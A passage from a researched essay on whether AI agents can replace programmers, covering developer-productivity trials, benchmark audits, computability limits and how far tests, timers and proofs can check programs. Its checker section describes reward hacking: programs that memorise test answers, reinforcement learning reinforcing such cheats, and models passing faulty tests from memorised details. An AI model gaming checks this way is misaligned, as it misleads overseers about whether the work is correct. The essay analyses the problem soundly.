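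His second premise, that nobody can write the understanding down, is weaker. Sumner's translation guide shows that part of it can go into text. *Harness engineering* describes how a small team at OpenAI went further, building a product of about a million lines in five months with agents writing the code and even the file that tells agents how to work in it. Output increased as the team grew from three engineers to seven, so the newcomers and their agents evidently learned enough about the program to add to it. Still, the program was only five months old, and the first engineers may have supplied whatever the files left out.

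Bun does not test Naur's argument, because Sumner took care to preserve the team's understanding. He kept the old architecture and had the agents translate the code closely, and he says anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. By Naur's argument, Danjou's port is more worrying, because its owner knows what the program should do but can't easily judge how the code does it.

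Naur thought that reviving a dead program from its text was almost hopeless, and that a new team should often discard it and solve the problem from scratch. At the price of Bun's rewrite, more organisations could afford to do that, but without good tests they would lose the old program's fixes for unusual cases.

### Agents at work in existing projects

If Naur is right, agents should do worse in real projects than their scores on separate tasks suggest. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is based on separate tasks. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. By early 2026, the best model's horizon had passed ten hours, although that estimate was very uncertain because METR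 had few tasks that long.

The human times come from people who were new to the code. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times as fast, a task that takes a newcomer ten hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to two hours. So a model can have a long time horizon and still be of little benefit to someone who already knows the project.

METR's randomised trial, from early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which mostly meant an editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, including Sumner's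 and Toub's, though the gap between 11 days and a year is so large that the estimate could be far off and still show a benefit.

The slowdown itself is out of date. *Let's talk about LLMs* gives little weight to the claim that newer models have fixed the problem, since people have said so about every new model, but METR's follow-up gives the claim some support. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought both results probably underestimated the time saved, because many developers kept out of the experiment the tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. The models have improved a great deal since then.

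Finishing faster is only useful if the project accepts the code. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified judged 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human fixes. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the project, and the tests could not detect most of these faults. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now.

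One bad fix does little harm to a large program, but bad fixes accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this with 20 problems in which an agent has to extend its own earlier code again and again as the specification grows. None of the 11 models tested got through a whole problem without a mistake. The code became more repetitive in about 90% of the runs, and in 80% more of its complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions. Human-written projects that the researchers followed over time stayed about the same. This is what Naur's argument predicts, and here the agent did not even have the excuse that somebody else had written the code. (A person who had to continue a program after losing all memory of writing it might not do much better.)

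More recent models have trouble with private company code too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes, where the agent has to discover the company's own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score in September 2026, at 38.8%. These models solve most of the public bug-fixing tasks on which laboratories used to report scores, so the drop is probably real, though ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

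Industry figures show a similar pattern, though they can't isolate the effect of AI. *Let's talk about LLMs* cites a survey by the research group DORA, which linked AI use to more frequent releases and to more releases that needed urgent repair. It also cites the 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on other companies' code. In that report, only 70.8% of attempts to add changes to the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest share in over five years, and recovery from a failure took 13% longer than a year earlier. A team that produces code faster may attempt more changes, including riskier ones. Even so, the failures use up some of the time the agents save.

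### Working out what the job is

Another kind of contest, Japan's ISUCON, shows how programmers' work changes when everyone has an agent. Teams of up to three receive a slow web service and have eight hours to make it as fast as possible. The 2026 organisers decided to allow any use of AI. People who had practised on earlier problems were reporting that agents could quickly beat the old winning scores, and the organisers worried that the contest might become a test of who could spend the most on agents.

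*ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) describes a problem designed so that nobody could solve it just by reading the code. The problem was a photo-sharing service with users in Asia, Europe and America. All its servers shared one database in Asia, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. The intended solution was to divide the data so that each region could answer its own users from memory. An agent that began by optimizing individual functions could make each one faster but barely improve the score. Other clues were in the server's logs and the stored data.

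The organisers also left out the fault of sending the database a separate query for each item in a list. It had appeared in nearly every earlier contest, but agents now fix it at once. A total of 856 teams registered, and 662 completed at least one scored run. Some of the teams' messages to the organisers had evidently come straight from agents, since they quoted the relevant rule, listed numbered questions and promised to do nothing without permission. One team sent three of these messages in about eight minutes.

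In whywaita's judgement, agents had made development very fast, but people still had to find the real bottleneck and decide what to do about it. The design aimed for that result, and there was no AI-free group to compare the teams with. It is still informative that experienced engineers, with a year to think about it, chose diagnosis and setting priorities as the work where people could make a difference.

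Epoch AI has tested this side of work more directly, although mostly outside programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the context they needed, and graders held them to the same standards as an employee. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

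The value of a 65% score depends on the task. Two-thirds of a good chart can save a designer hours, whereas a billing system that handles two-thirds of cases correctly is a liability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. If that is typical, today's models reduce the essential work much less than the accidental work, and Brooks's third premise still mostly holds.

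Agents are therefore already better than people at translating a large program that has thorough tests, because they are much faster and usually cheaper, and the result can be at least as good once somebody has fixed the faults that the tests missed. They can also quickly produce a first version of a change to a system that a company has run for years, but an engineer who knows the system is still the better judge of whether the change belongs in it. For a new product, agents can now write in days what used to take a team months. There is no good evidence yet that they choose what to build better than people do. Nobody knows yet whether a program that agents have built and changed on their own stays easy to change for years, because these programs are too new.

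## Limits that bind every programmer

Some programs cannot exist, so neither a person nor a machine will ever write them. They include tools every programmer would like, such as one that can always determine whether a piece of code is correct. Unless people can do what the theorems behind this prove impossible for machines, the theorems are not evidence that machines cannot replace programmers, though people sometimes cite them that way.

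### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. A function for removing duplicates might never halt because a bug makes it examine the first item again and again. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts.

To prove it, suppose that such a program exists and call it H. We can use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever. If H outputs no, D halts. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs that D halts, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D doesn't halt, D halts. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

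The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle you could determine whether a program ever stops by running it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this method is impractical.

D is contrived, but the same problem arises with simple, natural programs. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a C program that takes a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and tries whole numbers, from zero upwards, until the polynomial equals zero. It stops at 3 for x² − 9 and runs forever for x² − 2. Those two cases are easy, but mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether the program will stop.

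### Rice's theorem and the perfect checker

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything else people want to know about a program. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program does and not on how it is written. The theorem applies whenever some programs have the property and others lack it.

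Removing duplicates correctly is one of these properties. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program does it. To find out whether any program A halts on an input *a*, we could write a new program that runs A on *a*, ignores the result, and then removes duplicates from its own list by a method known to work. The new program is correct exactly when A halts on *a*, because otherwise it never reaches the list. Checking the new program would therefore show whether A halts on *a*, which the halting theorem rules out as a general method.

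*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that teachers use Rice's theorem to examine marketing claims, including those for automated code review, whose guarantees can never be total. This is true of a tool that must give a correct yes or no for every program, but a tool that attempts less can still be completely reliable. It may sometimes answer "unknown", or reject some good programs to be sure of rejecting the bad ones, as Rust's compiler does with memory errors. It may also require a proof with each program, since checking a finished proof is easy. Rice's theorem did not stop Green's QA3 from proving the programs it wrote correct, because QA3 did not have to judge every possible program.

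A tool that may answer "unknown" can still decide whether many programs halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if each of 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools would halt on all inputs. A correct answer earned at most two points. A model lost 32 points for wrongly stating that a program always halts and 16 for the opposite mistake, while "unknown" scored zero. The researchers sampled ten answers per program and counted a verdict only if the answers agreed.

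Under these rules, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and would have come second, behind a specialized tool called PROTON. It left only about 3% of the programs undecided. It was much worse at proving its verdicts. When it correctly judged that a program could run forever, it described a valid endless run only 41% of the time. GPT-5 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better. But the competition's organizers already knew the right answer for every program, so the test left out any program that nobody had been able to decide.

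### The full employment theorem

A similar argument rules out a perfect compiler, meaning one that always produces the shortest program equivalent to the one it receives. For any program A and input *a*, we can write a program that runs A on *a*, prints nothing, and stops when A does. If A never halts on *a*, the shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. If A does halt, the compiler has to return something else. Checking the compiler's output would then solve the halting problem, so no such compiler can exist.

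Every correct compiler handles at least one program imperfectly, and adding a rule for that program improves it. Computer scientists jokingly call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers. In this sense compilers can be improved without end, though the later improvements may be too small to matter. A machine could add the rules too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee work for people.

A compiler can produce the best possible result for many particular programs. If a program is short enough, a computer can find the best version by trying every shorter program.

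### Massalin's superoptimizer

*Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper by Henry Massalin of Columbia University, describes a program for the Motorola 68020 processor. The program takes a short piece of machine code and generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one of them does the same job.

One job was to return −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. An ordinary compiler used nine instructions. Massalin thought most programmers would need eight and clever ones six, but the superoptimizer found a way to do it in four:

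1. Double the number, which pushes its sign into a one-bit store called the carry flag.
2. Subtract a second register and the carry flag from that same register, which leaves −1 there if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled number, which sets the carry flag to 1 unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry flag.

For a negative number, the last step gives −2 + 1 = −1. For zero it gives 0 + 0 = 0, and for a positive number it gives 0 + 1 = 1. The code never compares the number with zero or jumps to a different instruction, though a person's version normally would.

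Fast checking made the search practical. Massalin's first version compared programs by logic, checked about 40 a second and could not handle programs longer than three instructions. The second tested 50,000 a second by running each candidate on a few well-chosen numbers, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminated almost all the wrong ones immediately. Massalin inspected the survivors by hand and never found an incorrect one.

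The number of candidates still grows exponentially. If each position can hold any of 20 instructions, there are 20ⁿ programs of length n:

| Length | Candidates | Time at 50,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | 3 seconds |
| 8 | 26 billion | 6 days |
| 12 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,600 years |
| 16 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 415 million years |

Massalin's program nevertheless reached 12 instructions in several hours. Five hours is enough to test 900 million candidates, equivalent to between five and six choices at each of the 12 positions. Massalin kept the number of choices this low by allowing only part of the processor's instruction set and skipping wasteful sequences, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X. With these restrictions, the number of candidates grows more slowly as programs get longer, but still exponentially. With 20 choices per position, a computer a million times as fast could handle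 programs only four or five instructions longer.

Massalin found the tool most useful as an aid to a human programmer, who could optimize small sections and keep the overall design readable. The longest program it produced has 18 instructions and converts an eight-digit decimal number to binary. Its parts were optimized separately, which doesn't guarantee that the whole program is as short as possible.

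### Levin's universal search

Massalin's method tries programs in order of length and needs to test each one quickly, because a program that is slow or never halts would hold up the rest. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a way around this for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. His method runs all programs at once but gives the shorter ones more time.

A program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time. A 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. No program must be the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to no more than one. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

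Suppose the best program for the problem has length *l* and would take *t* steps by itself, including the check. It gets one step in every 2^*l*, so the search finishes after at most 2^*l* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*l* depends on the program but not on the size of the input. Levin's search is therefore as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor, and nobody has to know what that program is.

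But the constant is enormous. For a 100-bit program, which is only about 12 characters of ordinary text, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If the program alone would run in a millionth of a second, the search is guaranteed to finish only within 40 quadrillion years, nearly three million times the age of the universe.

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) reduced the factor to 5 with an algorithm that searches for proofs as well as programs. It covers any program that can be proved correct and proved to meet a quickly computable time limit. But the algorithm may first have to go through every proof shorter than the one it needs, and this delay roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof length. Because the delay doesn't grow with the input, the smaller factor eventually outweighs it, but only on inputs far too large to occur in practice.

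In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin is not convinced that the constants have to be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove difficult theorems, so he thinks they probably contain an efficient and fairly general way of guessing, though he admits that this is only a feeling. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asks the related question of whether the overhead could grow much more slowly than exponentially with program length.

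Learning is the practical way to reduce the factor. If a programming language has a built-in command for removing duplicates, a program that removes duplicates can be written in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search time. A trained model saves more bits by making whole patterns of useful code likely. If it writes the right program once in a million attempts, that program is in effect about 20 bits long, because 2²⁰ is about a million. AlphaCode, which generated up to millions of samples per problem, worked in roughly this range. Cutting the effective length from 100 bits to 20 makes the search about 10²⁴ times as fast.

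Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that training can speed up finding a solution by a factor of at most 2^*I*, where *I* is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. *I* cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, meaning the length of the shortest program for that process. More examples from a very simple process would therefore soon stop helping. Achille and Soatto take the steady gains from adding data as a sign that human-made data are still far from that point. Their theory assumes a reliable checker, which they acknowledge most real problems don't have.

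### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that a search method which does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. If every possible problem is equally likely, all methods have the same average performance, so none is better than trying programs at random.

Suppose three candidate programs, A, B and C, can each pass or fail, which gives eight possible sets of results. If all eight are equally likely, learning that A passes gives no information about B or C, and each still has an even chance of passing. It makes no difference which program the search tries next, so experience can't help it choose, and a human programmer would do no better.

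Real programming problems are different. If a program passes nine tests out of ten, a slightly altered version is much more likely to pass all ten than a random string of symbols is. Anything a customer asks for also has a description short enough for the customer to give, whereas hardly any of the problems in the theorem's average could be written down. A complete list of passes and failures for all 300-bit programs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, and most such lists have no description much shorter than the list itself.

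Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested the premise on data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They could compress most of the real datasets they tried by far more than ten bits, while at most about one random string in 500 can be shortened by even that much. Networks designed to recognize images also learned useful patterns in tables of airline delays after the researchers rearranged the tables as pictures. So quite different problems share enough structure for one learner to exploit. The experiments were mostly about classification, not programming, but code probably has at least as much structure as airline delays.

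### Tasks with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program, so even a perfect search could not always find one. For any speed-up, such as a thousandfold, there is a task for which every program has an alternative that is faster by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. That alternative can be improved by as much again, and so on. An ideal programmer with unlimited time could keep improving the program forever, but no algorithm can generate the whole series of improvements.

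The tasks in Blum's theorem are artificial. Everyday tasks often require a minimum number of steps, such as the 10,000 reads needed to remove duplicates from a list of 10,000 items, and the hardware limits how fast those steps can run. Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs that can be proved correct. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, also relies on proofs.

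### Hard problems and P versus NP

Programs can solve some problems, but perhaps none can solve them fast enough to be useful. One such problem is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Checking a coloring is quick, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It was still open in early December 2026.

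If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists expect, no programmer will ever write a program that colors every colorable network quickly, meaning in polynomial time. If P equals NP, Levin's search already does this, but the constant factor in its running time makes it useless in practice. Either way, a program may find good approximate answers, as the best entries in AtCoder's heuristic contests do.

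An apparent limit of this kind may only reflect a lack of ideas. Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged a seminar over the apparent rule that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as it does by the school method. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way, and later methods need little more than n steps. Many supposed limits on what software can do are also unproven.

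### Do people escape these limits?

The argument that undecidability protects programmers is roughly that no machine can decide whether every program is correct, programmers have to decide whether programs are correct, and therefore no machine can do their job.

The conclusion follows only if programmers can decide the question for every program. If they can't, the theorems limit them as much as they limit machines. No one is known to be able to always tell whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and Bun's human developers spent years fixing memory errors they hadn't noticed when they wrote the code.

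In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument that people are exempt from these limits, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. Lucas started from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of formal rules covering enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A machine that proves theorems follows such a set of rules. Lucas argued that a person can recognize that the statement the machine can't prove is true, and so can't be that machine.

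The argument also works for statements about programs. Suppose a machine M prints statements it has proved about programs and never prints a false one. We can then write a program G that reads everything M prints and halts if and only if it finds the statement "G never halts". If M printed that statement, G would halt, and the statement would be false. So M never prints it, and G never halts. We therefore know something true about G that M can never print. Adding the statement to M's rules doesn't remove the limit, because we can write a new G for the improved machine.

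The argument's weak point is its assumption that M never prints anything false. To use the argument against a machine that supposedly matches their reasoning, people would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a falsehood. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this objection with Lucas before Lucas published. M can also follow the same steps as the reader and print "if M never prints a falsehood, G never halts". To go further and conclude that G never halts, the reader has to assume that M never prints a falsehood.

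The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out Lucas's answer and the main objections. Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but said that they treat contradictions as mistakes and drop them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. However, people can hold inconsistent beliefs for years without noticing, and a machine can also have a procedure for withdrawing conflicting claims.

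In 1994 Penrose published a second version of the argument, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives in steps. Suppose my reasoning is exactly some formal system F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F with the added assumption that I am F. I can then see that this larger system's Gödel statement is true, which the system itself cannot prove, so I am not F. The second step again requires me to know that my reasoning is sound, which few programmers would claim to know.

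Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, objected that people might be machines too complicated to understand themselves. In that case, they could never write down the Gödel statement they are supposed to recognize as true. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, defends Lucas and Penrose against both objections. He considers Benacerraf's misconceived and thinks an intuitionist, who equates mathematical truth with provability, may be able to answer Putnam's. That answer would rescue the argument only for people who accept the intuitionist view of mathematics.

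*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) is the most thorough reply. Koellner wrote out the assumptions about proof and truth that the two sides seem to share and used results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to show that no argument from those assumptions can establish that the mind surpasses every machine. The assumptions do imply Gödel's weaker claim that either an ideal human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind can never prove. Gödel believed the first but did not think he could prove it. The paper covers Lucas's argument and Penrose's 1989 version, and leaves Penrose's 1994 version to a sequel.

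The main premise of the argument from undecidability is that the human intellect is free of the limits on machines. Turing gave the simplest reply in 1950, when he noted that people had asserted this without proof, and it remains unproven.

Even if the premise were true, it would not show that people write better software. Lucas claimed only that a mind outdoes any given machine in one respect, which is recognizing the truth of a statement constructed to defeat that machine. His argument also concerns machines that never contradict themselves, and today's language models often contradict themselves. A company with a broken billing system needs whoever is right more often about billing systems, and undecidability is no reason to expect that to be a person.

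## Checking whether a program does what was wanted

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is correct for every program, but a more common problem is a checker that tests for the wrong thing. The specification can differ from what people want, and the checker may cover only part of the specification, so a program can pass every check and still be useless.

### What a sorting program has to do

Suppose a shop wants a program that sorts lists of order numbers from lowest to highest, and the checker tests it on three lists. A program can pass by storing the three right answers and returning an empty list for everything else. Memorizing the answers takes more work when there are more tests, but a program could still pass any fixed set of tests this way.

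A rule that covers every list can still let a wrong program pass. If a sorting program's output only has to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule, since an empty list has no items out of order. The full specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement on the number of times, the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. For any list of numbers, only one output meets the full specification.

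Few specifications are as complete as this one, yet it still leaves out things the shop cares about. It sets no time limit, so a program could try every possible order of the list until it found the right one. For 20 numbers, that could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. The shop may also have wanted the newest orders first. Tests and proofs based on this specification wouldn't reveal that mistake, because the program does what the specification requires, so somebody has to ask the shop what it wanted.

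### Can an optimizer become better than its checker?

An optimizer, in this context, is any process that generates many programs and favors those with high scores, which includes both search and reinforcement learning. A common argument holds that an optimizer can't become better than its checker:

1. The optimizer learns what people want only from the checker's scores.
2. If two programs get the same score, the optimizer has no reason to prefer the better one.
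3. Every practical checker gives some bad programs the same score as good ones, or a higher score.
4. So the optimizer can't reliably improve beyond the point where the checker stops telling good programs from bad ones.

In a more worrying version of the argument, further optimization makes the results worse. If wrong programs with perfect scores outnumber the right ones, a wider search may find a wrong one first. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has happened with bug-fixing programs that predate language models. Long and Rinard studied two of these programs and found that wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The programs found fewer correct fixes when they could consider more kinds of fix but still accepted an early one that passed.

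Language models have an advantage because they don't learn what people want only from the scores. A base model has been trained on thousands of sorting functions, so it would hardly ever write one that returns an empty list. Most of the programs it writes that pass three tests really do sort. Reinforcement learning can weaken this protection, because it changes which programs the model is likely to write. If the model happens to write a program that stores the test answers, and that program gets full marks, training makes the model more likely to do the same again.

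The other two premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it depends on what the checker can distinguish, not on what the checker or the person running it could write. Checking is often much easier than writing. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

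In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a prediction, known as verifier's rule or verifier's law. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on, and writing a fast sorting program meets all of them: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

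Many tasks are not easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and it could take years to find out whether a new diet is healthy. Wei notes that preparation, such as writing thorough tests for a coding problem, can make later checks easier, but the result then depends on how good the preparation was.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so this record shows little about how AI would do on them. He makes checking seem easier than it is when he writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

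### A novice in charge of an expert

Suppose a novice who can't program hires an expert to write the fastest possible sorting program. The novice has the full specification, and the expert must submit each program with a proof that it meets that specification. The novice runs a proof checker, rejects any program whose proof fails, times the rest on some long lists, and keeps the fastest. After a hundred rounds, the novice may have the fastest sorting program in the world without understanding its code.

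The novice's lack of skill therefore doesn't limit the expert's, and the expert could be a machine that programs better than any human. But the novice gets only what the stopwatch and the proof checker measure. If the timed lists are all nearly in order, the expert can win with a program that is slow on shuffled ones. The winning program might also use far too much memory, or be impossible for another programmer to change. The novice may not think of these problems, and an expert who earns more for a faster time has no reason to mention them.

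This arrangement would work for other software to the extent that people can prove or measure whether the software does what they want. They can do this for nearly everything they want from a sorting program, but for much less of what they want from a shop's billing system.

The four checkers in common use would each let different faults through in a sorting program:

| Checker | What it can establish | What can still get through |
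|---|---|---|
| Tests | The output is right for the chosen lists | Memorized answers |
| Timer | The program is fast on the chosen lists | Wrong output, or slowness on other lists |
| Formal proof | The output meets the specification for every list | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Model judge | The code looks right to another model | Convincing mistakes |

### Tests that reject good programs and accept bad ones

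A test can be too strict as well as too weak. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task didn't mention. One task, for example, asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code, but the tests could run only if the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never named. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe.

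The 138 tasks were ones that o3 found hard, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound task, and had not memorized the original fixes, would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up just six points in half a year, so the plateau may have come more from the tests than from the models. Models can also pass faulty tests by using memorized details, which hides the faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a name that the tests required but the task didn't mention. The name came from a later version of the project.

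OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more varied tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and that a separate group of engineers counted 249. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but even by the lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

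Other researchers have since tried to repair the benchmark. A corrected version changes 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often weak tests accept wrong fixes. A model wrote fixes for SWE-bench Verified that passed the original tests but contained a subtle mistake, then wrote new tests to catch those mistakes. The original tests had accepted 11,041 fixes from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

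One Django task was to change how the framework hands a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' fixes left out this conversion and still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text.

Some of the rejected fixes may be acceptable, though. The summary of the Django task in *SWE-ABS* doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so a developer could call the new test unfair for much the same reason that OpenAI objected to the function name. Wu and colleagues warn that additional tests can reject valid solutions while exposing missed faults. Still, a fifth is a large share, and other audits have also found tests that miss faults. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a finding that 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept at least one incorrect fix.

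Faulty tests probably do more harm in training than in a ranking. Training a model on a test that is too strict makes it less likely to write correct programs, and training it on a weak one can make it more likely to write wrong programs. People who work towards a fixed set of tests have the same problem. One study that Wu and colleagues review found that novice programmers' fixes passed the tests they had worked with but failed others.

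### Timers

Timing programs can still show which is faster after they all pass the tests, and even after they all outrun anything a person has written, so it is a good guide for a long search. A second check is needed to confirm that the output is right, because a program that returns a list unchanged will beat any program that sorts it.

A timer also measures a program on particular inputs and a particular machine, so a search can end with a program that is fast only on those inputs or that machine. Random variation causes another error: if a program's running time varies by 3% from one run to the next, a single run can't confirm a 1% improvement. A search that times a thousand versions once each and keeps the fastest will often keep one whose time was short by chance. Repeating the measurements on new inputs reduces both errors but makes every round of the search take more computing time.

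### Proofs, and who checks the specification

A proof can cover every input, but writing one takes a lot of labor. Researchers have proved an operating system kernel and a C compiler correct, but such projects were rare. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. De Moura, who leads the development of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, addressed the subject two months later in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He noted that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct.

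AI could already prove smaller programs correct. The blog kirancodes describes how ten agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. They proved that compressing any data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided the size limit is large enough. Lean (2026) gives the full theorem.

The theorem covers every possible file, which no set of tests can do. But it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files. The agents' version also passed the library's tests, which cover some of what the proof leaves out.

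By September 2026, agents were working on proofs about a whole operating system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes many copies of Claude Code working in parallel on xv6, a small system used in teaching. The agents also write the specifications for individual functions, and may get some wrong. If a wrong specification creates a conflict between two parts of the kernel, the proof of the main theorem about the whole system fails, so the agents learn that there is a mistake. People can therefore concentrate on reading the main theorem and the assumptions behind it.

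If the main theorem is stated wrongly, there is no larger proof that depends on it and could reveal the mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such a case in a collection of security software that agents wrote and proved in the language Ada/SPARK. The specification for part of FrodoKEM, an encryption method, did not match the published standard, so the code was wrong even though it met its specification. To catch what the proofs missed, the project relied on standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that a proof checker can read, which would remove the step where this mistake occurred.

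In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built tools to check the answers of automatic logic solvers and wrote proofs that the tools are correct. No human reviewed the code. One tool was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. The project protected the specifications, because agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". The paper still considers the specifications, and the ordinary code that protects them, the weaker part of the system.

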